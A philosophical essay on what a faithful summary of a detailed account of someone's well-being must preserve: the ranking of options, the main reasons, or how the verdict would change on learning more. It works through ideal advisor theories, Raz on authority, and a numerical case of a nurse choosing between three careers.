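# What a faithful summary of a person's good must preserve: the ranking of options, the reasons, or what would change on learning more

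## A detailed account of someone's good, and why it has to be shortened

A person's good is whatever makes her life go well for her. Philosophers also call it well-being, welfare or non-moral good. The last term distinguishes it from moral goodness. As Tiberius notes in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, a life can be good for the person living it without being morally perfect or adding much to art or world peace.

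Some choices, such as which job to take or whether to have an operation, depend mostly on the chooser's own good, and quite often somebody else knows more about the matter than she does. This adviser might be a doctor, an old friend or even an intelligence far more capable than any human being. Suppose the adviser has worked out a *detailed account* of what is good for her: all the considerations that bear on her choice, how much each one counts, and how her options compare. The account is too long for her to read, so she gets a *summary*, a shorter text made from the account for her to use. A summary is *faithful* if it is true to the account, but it is hard to say in what respect it must be true. It might have to preserve the ranking of her options, the reasons behind the ranking, or how the ranking would change if she learned something new.

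### Ideal advisors

Theories of well-being disagree about what belongs in an account of someone's good. Hedonists would fill it with pleasures and pains, and objective list theorists with goods such as friendship and knowledge. A third kind of theory starts from what the person wants. It deserves the most attention here because its best-known versions already include an adviser.

The crudest version, on which a thing is good for someone just if she desires it, fails because people may not know enough about their options. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Ignorance can also hide a benefit, as when someone who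 would love pineapple has no desire to try it.

The usual repair is to ask what she would want if she knew enough. Theories that do this are called full-information theories, and Sobel lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Railton among their many supporters. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of them by Rosati (1995), calls the better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor". On these theories, what is good for her is what that advisor would have her pursue.

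In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached his definition of a person's good by rejecting simpler ones. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the aftermath without feeling it in advance. So the desire that counts has to be one he would have with the consequences fully present to his imagination. A choice can also be bad for him even if he never regrets it, because some kinds of conduct change what people want, and a man can live and die a "contented pig" when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good on the whole from his present viewpoint, as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every line of conduct open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick is a source of this theory but did not wholeheartedly believe it. He accepted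 the definition as intelligible, but thought it closer to common sense to add that reason tells a person to aim at his good.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. The principles of rational choice rule out many plans but usually leave several in what Rawls calls the maximal class, where each plan is better than every plan outside the class but no better than the others in it. The plan that determines a person's good is the one he would choose from this class with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. Someone who reasons well from incomplete information follows a "subjectively rational" plan, but may still miss his real good through no fault of his own.

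Richard Brandt's test is whether a desire would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995), quoting Brandt, explains as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Brandt asked for less knowledge than the others. Rosati points out that he required only the information available to the person, so his theory is not quite a full-information theory. He also meant people to use the test. In an example of Brandt's that Velleman (1988) retells in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a Harvard professor is weighing a post in Los Angeles, and Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer it after cognitive psychotherapy.

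### Railton's formula

Railton (1986) gives the most developed account of such an advisor in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. Railton then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's actual situation. In *Facts and Values*, a companion article from the same year that Shemmer quotes, Railton defines an individual's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of thought or of means-end reasoning.

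Railton doubles the "want" deliberately. Murphy (1999) observes that, of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton appeals to wants about wants. He needs them because A+ has become a different sort of creature from A, with different needs. For example, A+ has all the information there is, so he has no use for more, while A might benefit from a good deal of it.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would soon make him feel better. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Knowing all this, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

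A shorter text could keep or lose three parts of this picture. The first is a ranking, since Railton holds that A+'s views order A's possible interests from better to worse. The second is the separate goods that count for or against an option before anyone weighs them together. Railton calls each of these "a good for A", as distinct from "the good for A". The third is a body of fact about Lonnie's constitution, his tastes and the available drinks, which Railton calls the reduction basis. On his view, these facts make it true that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, and Lonnie-Plus's wanting Lonnie to have them is only a consequence. Railton was not writing about summaries, but his distinctions show how a short text could be true to the ranking and leave out the rest.

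Railton also placed a much-quoted condition on any theory of a person's good. Whatever is good for someone must have some link to what would appeal to him, "at least if he were rational and aware". A good that could fail to engage him in any such way would be "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates this with Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that all three are nevertheless good for her.

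Philosophers disagree about how much the condition demands. Dale Dorsey takes it to mean that a thing is good for a person only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, because infants, cats and dogs can fare well or badly but do not seem capable of valuing anything. He requires only that they have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

On either reading, the condition concerns the good itself, and Railton's wording allows for a person who is not yet "aware". Lonnie dislikes the thought of clear liquids. A summary that recommends them may not appeal to him, but that does not show that it misrepresents the account. Still, Railton expects that someone genuinely convinced that his informed self would not want him to want a thing would feel that this counted against acting on the desire, even if he still had it. If that is right, a bare recommendation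 can move a person a little before he has heard any reason for it.

### Why she cannot read it

Sidgwick remarked that his definition of a person's good involved "so elaborate and complex a conception" that it would be paradoxical to call it what people commonly mean. Shemmer traces how later versions became more elaborate through a series of amendments, each of which improved the theory but lengthened the account. The person must first know about the option she is considering. She must also know about the alternatives, since a preference formed in ignorance of them is poorly grounded. She must be able to understand what she has learned. Finally, she must in some sense have experienced all the lives open to her, because she can't use facts about two films to decide which to see unless she knows how each would affect her.

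Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* takes this to its extreme. A being with truly full information would need vastly more memory and representational power than any human has, and Carlsmith imagines his own idealised self as a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. When asked what is so good about it, he can say only that it is "kind of like happiness". Part of the trouble is that the listener may be unable to understand his reasons, but a full account would become too long for her to take in well before it became too hard to understand.

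Suppose a woman has three options and an adviser who is well informed but not omniscient. Ten things about her next few years could each go one of two ways. For example, her father may or may not recover, and the employer may keep or lose its funding. That makes 1,024 possible courses of events under each option and 3,072 in all, and the adviser would still have to describe her daily life in each of them.

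Rawls insists that a rational plan is not a "detailed blueprint" for a whole life. It is sparse about the distant future, and the person fills in the particulars as she goes. But choosing the plan still requires a much more detailed comparison, because Rawls has the chooser take every relevant fact into account and imagine living out each candidate.

Rawls gives a second reason for brevity. He argues that deliberation is an activity like any other, and that a rational person continues it only until the likely improvement in her plan is just worth the time and effort. He was writing about thinking, but the rule applies equally well to reading. Even if someone could read three thousand pages about her next job, doing so might not be worth her time.

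### A true summary of a false account

Whether the account is right is a separate question from whether the summary is faithful to it. In *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, Railton (1989) points out that people treat remarks about someone's good like other assertions: they argue for them, offer evidence, and take them to be true or false. An account can therefore be wrong. It can also be wrong in principle if full information is the wrong standard, as critics such as Rosati argue. Zhuang recently renewed this criticism in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Even with a correct theory, adviser and client would still face the difficulty Tiberius raises, that nobody has access to her own ideal psychology.

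Faithfulness concerns only the second question. Suppose Lonnie's adviser misdiagnoses him and writes an account in which milk is the best option. The summary "drink milk" is faithful to that account but bad for Lonnie. If the adviser writes "drink water" by mistake, Lonnie gets excellent advice from an unfaithful summary.

The standards for a summary therefore do not depend on the ideal advisor theories. A hedonist's or an objective list theorist's account of someone's good will also contain considerations, a view of how much each matters, and a comparison of options. Any of these accounts can be too long, and a summary of it can be faithful or unfaithful.

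### Three standards

We need a few terms to state the standards exactly. The *menu* is the set of options the person can choose from at a given time. The *verdict* is what the account implies about which option is best or how the options rank. A *reason* is a feature of an option that counts for or against it in the account, and its *weight* is how much it counts. The *weighing rule* turns a set of reasons into a verdict.

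- A summary is *verdict-preserving* if the reader gets from it the account's ranking of the options on her menu.
- A summary is *reason-preserving* if it contains the account's main reasons as they stand in the account.
- A summary is *revision-preserving* if a reader who learns a new fact changes the verdict when, and as, the account would change it.

None of the philosophers above uses these labels. The standards differ in what they let a summary leave out. "Drink clear liquids, not milk" can be verdict-preserving for Lonnie without mentioning his dehydration, but a reason-preserving summary has to mention it. A revision-preserving summary has to leave him able to respond correctly if, for example, he learns that the local water is contaminated.

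That last standard needs some care when the account comes from an ideal advisor. Sidgwick's and Rawls's choosers foresee everything, so no further fact could overturn their verdicts. Real advisors are closer to Brandt's version, in which the person has only the available information. Their accounts rest on what was known at the time of writing, and new information keeps appearing. The facts that the person might still find out are the *learnable facts*, and a revision-preserving summary needs to preserve only how the account would change in light of these.

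### The case of Ines

Ines, a nurse with an ailing father, can stay in nursing (A), take a research post abroad (B), or retrain as a teacher nearby (C). Her adviser has a detailed account of how each option would go for her, in which five reasons matter.

| Reason | A: stay in nursing | B: research post abroad | C: retrain as a teacher nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with her ailing father | 6 | 0 | 4 |
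| Absorbing work | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Sleep | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Friends | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Money | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **12** | **13** |

Each number gives the weight of a reason in favour of an option, so it already includes the reason's importance. Money never scores above 3 because the differences in pay matter little to how Ines's life would go. The research post scores 8 for absorbing work because that work would matter to her a great deal. The weighing rule is addition, and the verdict is that C ranks above B and B above A, with only one point between neighbours. C ranks first even though it scores highest outright only on sleep and comes last on money.

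Ines could read the table's fifteen numbers in a minute, but they stand in for an account that she could not read in a year, with entries for details such as her father's bad winters and the light in the laboratory. The table is small so that anyone can check by hand what a given summary keeps and drops.

Adding the scores is also a simplification. Reasons can interact: an hour with her father may be worth less to Ines after a night without sleep, and adding independent scores misses this. Some goods may not fit on one scale at all. Sidgwick spoke of greater and lesser good only on the assumption that its elements are "capable of quantitative comparison". Rawls's maximal class contains plans that his principles cannot rank against each other, and Tiberius doubts that a person has a single best life rather than several that are roughly equally good for her. An account built on their views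 might rank B and C equally or leave them unranked. It would still include a looser verdict ("either B or C, but not A"), the reasons for it, and the facts that could change it.

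## Keeping the ranking of the options the person faces

The verdict-preserving standard is the least demanding of the three. It requires that Ines learn the account's ranking of A, B and C from her summary, whatever else the summary omits. The standard has three versions, which are stronger or weaker depending on how much of the ranking she has to learn.

- *Best option only.* She learns which option comes first. For this, "C" is enough.
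- *Whole ranking.* She learns the order of all her options: "C, then B, then A".
- *Ranking with gaps.* She also learns how far apart they are: "C, then B, then A, in equal steps".

However strong the ranking requirement is, the adviser may leave out all the reasons. If he only has to preserve the best option, he may also leave out the order of A and B, though Ines will need it if the teaching course turns out to be full. With the whole ranking, she would have that order, but she still couldn't tell whether C is slightly or much better than the next option. If the account doesn't rank B against C, the adviser must not invent an order, so a summary that says only "C" would be unfaithful.

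### Why risky choices need the gaps

Suppose the teaching course has more applicants than places, and Ines must accept or refuse the research post before she hears whether she has a place on the course. If she refuses the post and doesn't get a place, she stays in nursing. She must therefore choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives her either C or A.

Let *p* be her chance of a place, and let each letter stand for that option's total in the account. If it makes sense to average the totals by probability, as standard decision theory does, the gamble is worth *p*C + (1 − *p*)A. This is more than B when

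*p* > (B − A) / (C − A).

With Ines's totals, the right-hand side is (12 − 11) / (13 − 11), or one half, so she should gamble if her chance of a place is greater than one half. The table compares her account with two invented ones that rank the options in the same order.

| Account | A | B | C | Chance of a place needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's | 11 | 12 | 13 | 50% |
| Nursing much worse | 2 | 12 | 13 | 91% |
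| Teaching much better | 11 | 12 | 21 | 10% |

"C, then B, then A" is a correct summary of all three accounts, but they can still recommend different choices. If Ines's chance is 70 per cent, she should take the research post according to the second account and apply for the course according to the other two.

The adviser doesn't have to give her the totals. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 would produce the same threshold as 13, 12 and 11, because only the relative size of the gaps affects the result. But relative sizes aren't enough for her to judge how much trouble it is worth taking to get C instead of B. She also needs a comparison with something familiar, for example that moving from B to C is worth about a third as much to her as the extra sleep she would get by leaving nursing for teaching.

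An adviser who foresaw the problem could rank "refuse the post and apply for the course" as a fourth option instead of giving the gaps. But its rank depends on her chance of getting in, which he may not know.

### The case for stopping at the verdict

People usually ask for advice because they have to choose something. If a one-line summary leads Ines to the option she would have picked after reading the whole account, she ends up with the same job, the same evenings with her father and the same amount of sleep. Anyone who wants the summary to include more has to explain what she has missed.

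The standard is also easy to test. Researchers can give readers the summary, ask them to rank the options, and compare their answers with the account. Computer science research on "decision-focused summarization" starts from a similar idea. The test needs more than one reader or case, because a reader who guessed would pick the best of three options a third of the time and get the whole order right a sixth of the time. Checking whether a summary contains the main reasons is harder, because people first have to agree on which ones those are.

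Finally, this standard allows the shortest text. The length of a verdict depends on the number of options, not the length of the account, so "C, then B, then A" would do equally well for three pages or three thousand. A person can also give a verdict when they can't explain the reasons. Carlsmith's galaxy Joe could barely explain what was good about his favourite world, but he could easily say that it was his favourite. Sometimes there is no time for reasons. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of shouting at someone to look out because the ice on the river is giving way under his feet. They think he ought to heed the warning even if it comes from a stranger.

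### Raz on directives that replace reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) how an instruction can stand in for the reasons behind it. He wanted to know what could justify one person's authority over another, and he had governments mainly in mind, though he meant his answer to apply much more widely. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes its three main claims:

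- *Dependence.* Authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct.
- *Normal justification.* The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would probably do better by the reasons that apply to her if she accepted his directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.
- *Pre-emption.* She should not add a directive to her other reasons when she decides what to do. It takes the place of at least some of them.

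Star and Delmas illustrate this with a speed limit. A driver who sticks to the posted limit will probably do better in the long run than one who keeps judging for herself what speed is safe.

Pre-emption prevents double counting, though it can sound like a demand for blind obedience. Suppose Ines reads "C" and treats it as one more consideration, worth a single point. She then adds the two things she can easily judge for herself, time with her father and time with her friends. On those, A scores 8, C scores 6 and B scores 0. The extra point only brings C up to 7, so she stays in nursing. But the adviser had already counted her father and her friends when ranking C first. Ines has therefore counted them twice and given almost no weight to her work, her sleep or her pay.

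Raz's claims support the verdict-preserving standard, though he was not writing about summaries. Because of dependence, a text that states no reasons can still be properly based on them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* explains that Raz distinguishes conforming to a reason, which is doing what it favours, from complying with it, which is doing so because of that reason. If Ines chooses C on her adviser's word, she conforms to the balance of the reasons in the account without knowing what they are.

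An adviser who left out the verdict could use much the same defence that Raz gives one who leaves out the reasons. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2007) describes a hypothetical authority that performs only a "partial service", telling people which of the reasons that apply to them are most relevant but leaving them to weigh those reasons themselves. If they decide better with this help than without it, such an authority could satisfy the normal justification thesis. An adviser who told Ines what to think hardest about, and left the ranking to her, might satisfy it too.

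### Whether advice about one's own good meets Raz's conditions

Raz did not think that expert advice about a person's good normally amounts to authority over her. He disputed the question with Stephen Darwall, who holds that nobody has authority over another person without the standing to hold that person to account. In an example that McBride discusses, Darwall imagines entrusting his retirement savings to a financial expert and simply following her directives. He would do better by following them and has no good reason not to, so the normal justification thesis seems to be satisfied, but the expert has no right to his obedience. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that the benefits of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she is one.

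Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, meaning authority over what Darwall does. She has epistemic authority instead. If she thinks that a certain fund is best, Darwall should believe it because she is an expert. But once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so the normal justification thesis is not satisfied after all. Traffic rules are different because when a legislator tells everyone to drive on the left, the instruction itself helps make the left the correct side to drive on.

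Ines's adviser is much more like the financial expert than the legislator, because C was the best option for her before he mentioned it. If Raz is right, she owes him no obedience and just gains a well-founded belief. The verdict-preserving standard requires only that belief, so it doesn't matter that Raz would refuse to call the adviser an authority. But although Ines now knows as well as her adviser which option is best, she doesn't know why. If she later has to choose between two teaching courses, she will have to ask him again.

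Raz's reply also assumes that the expert is giving conditional advice, namely that if Darwall is going to invest in a pension fund, he should choose this one. McBride points out that the expert would need to know about much more than pensions to tell him outright to invest in it. "C" is unconditional advice of this kind. A careers expert could tell Ines which course to take if she wants to teach, but nobody could tell her that teaching is best without knowing about her father, her friends and her sleep. The detailed account is assumed to contain all this, whereas a human adviser rarely knows so much.

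Star and Delmas suspect that our ignorance about what is good for others explains why people doubt that anyone could have authority over another adult's own good. We are unsure how to weigh the things that make a life go well, or even which theory of well-being is correct, and we often don't know enough about the other person's preferences. Star and Delmas ask us to imagine a teacher who knows completely what is best for her student, and a student who is justified in believing that she does. They think it would no longer be strange to call this teacher a genuine authority.

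The example depends on the student's belief being justified. Star and Delmas compare a life coach you have hired with a stranger who has secretly collected highly accurate information about you and turns up with a life-changing instruction. On Raz's view, the stranger lacks authority, however accurate his information, because you have no good grounds for trusting him. Raz requires that a person be able to know that the adviser knows better. Star and Delmas add that it is hard to say how strict this requirement should be. If it is too weak, nobody will find the authority plausible, and if it is too strong, the person simply believes the adviser, who then has only epistemic authority. A bare "C" gives Ines no grounds for trust at either level, so she has to look elsewhere, perhaps to the adviser's record with other people.

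Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, also limits authority to matters on which it is better for a person to conform to reason than to decide for herself. Career choices may well fall outside that limit, since Raz believes that making one's own decisions is part of a good life. He used this to explain why a cookery teacher can't insist that a pupil follow the recipe, even if the dish would turn out better. Star and Delmas accept the point, and in their example the all-knowing teacher would often know that her student should make his own decision, or his own mistakes, and might tell him only "Be yourself!"

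The table for Ines has no row for the value of making her own decision. Suppose that doing so would add 3 points to whichever option she chose. She would then get 13 if she took C on her adviser's word, but 15 if he said nothing and she settled on B after thinking it over. In this case, a verdict-preserving summary would leave her worse off than no summary.

That is a good reason for the adviser to hesitate before giving Ines the verdict, but it doesn't make "C" unfaithful, since C is still the account's best option. Ines might also get both benefits by making up her own mind before reading the summary. None of this matters much for Lonnie, the thirsty traveller, because a doctor can easily know that he needs water, he can easily know that she is a doctor, and he loses very little by not working it out for himself.

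### The sleep-only summary

The summary "C, then B, then A" meets the standard without giving Ines any reasons. A summary that gives her only one minor reason also meets it: "Sleep: 0 for nursing, 1 for the research post, 3 for teaching." If she ranks her options by these figures, she will put C first, B second and A last, as the account does. But sleep contributes only 4 of the 36 points in the table, and the match is a coincidence, because none of the other four rows gives the right order on its own.

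Sleep is decisive, but so are several of the other reasons, so its decisiveness doesn't justify mentioning sleep in this text and leaving out her father. Without sleep, A and B would have 11 points each and C would come last with 10. If we remove time with her father, or friends, the research post wins. If we remove absorbing work, A and C tie for first place. Money is the only reason we could remove without C losing its clear lead.

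The strongest version of the standard does exclude the sleep-only summary. By the sleep scores, C is twice as far above B as B is above A, but in the account the gaps are equal. Using the sleep scores, Ines would gamble on a place at any chance above a third. With a 40 per cent chance, she would refuse the research post when, according to the account, she should accept it. This result depends on the particular numbers, though, and a minor reason could happen to give the right gaps as well as the right ranking.

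Someone who asks only for the ranking might accept the sleep-only summary if they agree with the philosopher James Dreier that differences beyond verdicts matter little. They could argue that Ines chooses the right option, and that a false impression of why it is right does not harm that choice.

But the summary works only if Ines thinks about nothing else. If she remembers her father and adds his row to the sleep scores, C has 7 points, A has 6 and B has 1, so she gets the order of A and B wrong. The adviser can't solve this by telling her to stop thinking and trust the figures. On Raz's view, a directive may replace a person's own weighing because whoever issued it has already taken her reasons into account. The ranking "C, then B, then A" meets this condition because it reflects all five rows, but the sleep scores reflect only one, and Ines has no reason to let them replace the other four.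 Even by the defender's own standard, the sleep-only summary is much less secure than the bare ranking.

The obvious repair is to add a rule that the adviser need not give any reasons, but that any reason he does give must not misrepresent the account. The rule has to cover misleading impressions as well as false statements, because the sleep-only summary states nothing false, since 0, 1 and 3 are the account's own figures. The summary fails this broader rule because a reader who sees a single reason, with no hint that there are others, will naturally assume that it is the main one.

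The bare ranking counts as a faithful summary even though a text containing a true reason does not, and people make the same distinction elsewhere. A surgeon who recommends one operation over another without explanation may be unhelpful, but one who gives the smaller scar as the only reason misleads the patient about what is at stake.

The defender has to appeal to something besides the verdict to justify the new rule. If a summary matters only for the choice it leads to now, a false belief about sleep that leads to the right choice is harmless. The defender could say that the belief will cause trouble when new options turn up, but then faithfulness depends on more than the options Ines faces now. Or he could say that it is bad for Ines to be wrong about her own good even when the mistake has no bad consequences, but then he is admitting that the reasons matter for their own sake.

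Even with the rule, the adviser has to do very little to meet the standard. He could write "C, then B, then A. You would also sleep best as a teacher, though that is a small part of the case", and never mention her father.

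## Keeping the main reasons

The reason-preserving standard requires a summary to contain the account's main reasons as the account gives them, so it excludes any summary that leaves out Ines's father. The adviser still has to decide how to state a reason correctly and which reasons are the main ones.

### From reasons to a verdict

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) divides a moral theory into two parts. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context. The other, the *weighing relation*, specifies which sets of properties outweigh others. Dietrich and List call the pair a *reasons structure*. In utilitarianism, the only properties that matter are amounts of total welfare, and more welfare outweighs less. Dietrich and List were writing about what people morally ought to do, but an account of one person's good can have the same two parts.

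Ines's account gets from reasons to a verdict in four steps.

1. List the properties of each option on the menu. Teaching nearby would let her see her father often, give her more sleep, and oblige her to learn how an interactive whiteboard works.
2. Cross out the properties that don't matter. The whiteboard goes, and each option keeps a set of properties that do matter.
3. Compare these sets two at a time. In Ines's account the weights in a set simply add up, so teaching's set (13) outweighs those of the research post (12) and nursing (11).
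4. Pick the option whose set outweighs, or ties with, the set of every other option. This is C.

Let N(*x*, *K*) be the set of properties of option *x* that matter in context *K*, and let ⊵ mean "outweighs or ties with". An option *x* is right in *K* if N(*x*, *K*) ⊵ N(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*. This condition identifies only the best option or options, but the comparisons in step 3 also rank the others.

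The weighing relation need not rank every pair of sets. Suppose Ines's account doesn't rank B against C, though both outweigh A. By the formula above, no option is then right, because none outweighs or ties with all the others. Dietrich and List mention an alternative rule, on which an option is acceptable if no other option's set strictly outweighs its own. An adviser would do better with this rule, since it yields "either B or C, but not A".

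Dietrich and List object to representing a theory by a ranking of options alone, for two reasons. First, a ranking explains very little. If Ines asks why she should prefer C to B, "because C is better" only invites her to ask what makes it better. Second, some sensible verdicts don't fit any ranking. In an example they borrow from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest won't take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, she may not, because the medium piece is now the biggest. No fixed ranking of the three pieces gives both results, but the reason "it is the biggest piece on the plate" explains them. A summary that shortened this reason to "it is a big piece" would not explain both results.

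To state reasons as they stand in the account, a summary must present as important only what matters there, and it must give the reasons roughly their relative weights. "Think about your father, your work, your sleep, your friends and your pay" lists only things that matter but doesn't show how much each one matters, so two readers could accept the list and still disagree about how to apply it.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that their related work on people's preferences gives no informative explanation of what makes a property count. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist who selected only the colour of the cup would predict your preference correctly, though the colour is no reason for it. The sleep-only summary has a similar fault, because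 it predicts the account's ranking from a property that explains only a small part of it. But Ines's adviser doesn't have to infer the reasons from a ranking, because the account already lists five, including sleep.

Schwarz also distinguishes two kinds of reason that a short text can easily confuse. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella because it explains why the umbrella helps, but most people who carry one care about staying dry, not about rain in itself. The rows in Ines's table are things that matter to how her life goes, while "the laboratory is abroad" is more like the rain. A short summary should usually give the rows and add a fact of the other kind only if the reader couldn't guess it. Lonnie, the thirsty traveller, cares about feeling better, but he won't understand why water would help and milk wouldn't unless he is told that he is dehydrated.

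### Four meanings of "main"

The main reasons could be the ones on which the options differ greatly. For Ines these are absorbing work, with scores from 1 to 8, and time with her father, with scores from 0 to 6. Most people who saw the table would probably name these two, but using only them gives the wrong answer. The table below starts with these two and adds the other reasons one at a time.

| Reasons kept | A: nursing | B: research | C: teaching | Order |
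|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, father | 7 | 8 | 7 | B, then A and C level |
| Work, father, sleep | 7 | 9 | 10 | C, B, A |
| Work, father, sleep, friends | 9 | 9 | 12 | C, then A and B level |
| All five | 11 | 12 | 13 | C, B, A |

Teaching ranks second on Ines's two main reasons, her work and her father, but wins because of the smaller ones. A summary that mentioned only the main reasons would be accurate about what matters most to her, yet its readers would conclude that she should go abroad. A summary can therefore state the weightiest reasons correctly without preserving the verdict, and the sleep-only text shows that the reverse is also possible.

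A reason can also count as "main" if removing it would change which option comes first. This definition avoids the problem by tying the reasons to the verdict, but it hardly shortens Ines's account, because money is the only reason that can be removed while C stays clearly ahead. If the summary must preserve the whole ranking, money must stay too, because A and B tie without it.

This happens because the choice is close. Suppose teaching scored three points more on every row, for a total of 28. It would then stay in first place even if any one reason were removed, so the test would count none of them as main, though her father and her work would matter just as much. The test measures how narrowly an option wins, so it is a poor guide to the option's advantages.

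Removing reasons one at a time also hides that some of them cancel out. Ines's friends put C two points ahead of B, and money puts it two points behind. If the adviser leaves out only her friends, B wins, but if he leaves out both reasons, C stays one point ahead of B and the order is still C, B, A. Of the thirty ways to leave out some but not all of the five reasons, only two preserve the account's full order: keeping sleep alone, and keeping work, father and sleep.

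That suggests a workable rule, which combines the two meanings. The adviser starts with the reasons on which the options differ most and adds others until the verdict comes out right. For Ines he stops after three:

> Your work and your father matter most here. The research post is by far the best for your work and by far the worst for seeing your father, and nursing is the other way round. Teaching comes second on both, and you would sleep best as a teacher. That puts teaching slightly ahead of research, with nursing last.

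The rule begins with the weightiest reasons, so it excludes the sleep-only summary. It isn't perfect, because by the three-reason scores Ines should gamble on a place on the teaching course only if her chance of getting it is better than two thirds, while the full account puts the threshold at one half. If she may have to gamble, the adviser should also tell her that the gaps are about equal.

### Reasons that settle the matter whatever else is true

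A third meaning comes from computer science. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) wanted to explain the decisions of classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "admit" and "reject". They define a *sufficient reason* as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts might have been, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed. Researchers also call these abductive explanations (*Logic for Explainable AI*, 2023).

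One of their classifiers admits an applicant to college if she passed the entrance exam and meets at least one further condition: she has applied before, she has high grades, or she has work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons:

- he passed the exam and has applied before;
- he passed the exam and has work experience.

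Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience. Her exam result and grades together are the only sufficient reason for her admission, so Darwiche and Hirth are willing to say that she got in *because* of them. Greg has two sufficient reasons, so they can't pick out one set of facts for him. They join the two with an "or" to form what they call the *complete reason* for his admission, which is that he passed the exam and had either applied before or had work experience.

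A summary for Greg could give either sufficient reason and still be true and fully justify the decision. But if it gave only the first, he might conclude that his work experience hadn't counted. The adviser can't always list every sufficient reason, though, because some decisions have a very large number of them.

Darwiche and Hirth call a fact *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. For Greg, only the exam is necessary. Changing any one necessary fact while keeping all other facts the same would change the decision. This is close to the removal test and, like that test, may identify no facts at all, because the sufficient reasons for a decision may have no fact in common.

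A sufficient set of reasons may not be the smallest one available, even if nothing can be removed from it. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a rejected applicant with two sets of facts, each sufficient for the rejection. One set is a failed essay and a failed interview, and the other is the failed interview, a score below 1450 on the SAT admissions test and middling grades. No fact can be removed from either set, but an adviser who wanted a brief text would choose the first because it is shorter. Finding such sets can also be difficult. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), finding even one is NP-hard if we can assume nothing about how the decision rule is represented. Roughly, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, which might matter if there were thousands of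 reasons but hardly matters with five.

Ines's account adds up weights instead of checking conditions, so to apply the idea to her we have to decide how much the omitted scores could have varied. If each could have been anything from 0 to 8, only the whole table is sufficient. If any one row is left out, C leads B by at most six points on the other four, and the missing row could put B eight points ahead. Money, however, never scores above 3 in her account. If that would hold for any salary she might realistically get, no salary could put another option ahead of C, though one might tie with it, because C leads both rivals by 12 to 9 on the other four rows.

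The four-reason summary therefore has a guarantee that the three-reason one lacks. Work, father and sleep give the right order only because Ines's friends and pay happen to be as they are. The guarantee covers facts that could turn out differently, so the four-reason summary partly does what a revision-preserving summary does. It is also longer, and if her pay could matter a great deal to her, no shorter text would offer the guarantee.

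### Reasons the person recognises as hers

Finally, the main reasons might be the ones that Ines would recognise as her own. This is worth considering because she has to act on the summary, and she may well ignore it if she recognises nothing in it that she cares about. Where an account allows equally good explanations, as Greg's does, the adviser could sensibly pick the one closest to what the reader cares about.

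But using it to decide what to leave out would make the summary faithful to Ines's opinions rather than to the account. Like many nurses, she may have worked nights for so long that she no longer thinks sleep matters. If the adviser leaves sleep out for this reason, C drops from first place to last. Railton's condition that a good must be able to appeal to a rational and aware person doesn't support the omission, since she may be unaware of what the lost sleep is doing to her.

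What Ines recognises should therefore affect how the adviser explains a reason more than whether he includes it. "You would sleep better" may mean little to her, while "you would stop falling asleep at your father's bedside" might mean a lot. Both state the same row of the table. The adviser must still not give sleep more weight than it has in the account just because he has found a vivid way to describe it.

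### When the force of a reason depends on the others

All these tests become harder to apply if the weight of one reason depends on which other reasons are present, a view philosophers call *holism* about reasons. Dietrich and List quote its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may carry no weight in another, or even count against it. For example, an act's illegality usually counts against doing it, but can count in favour if the point is to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

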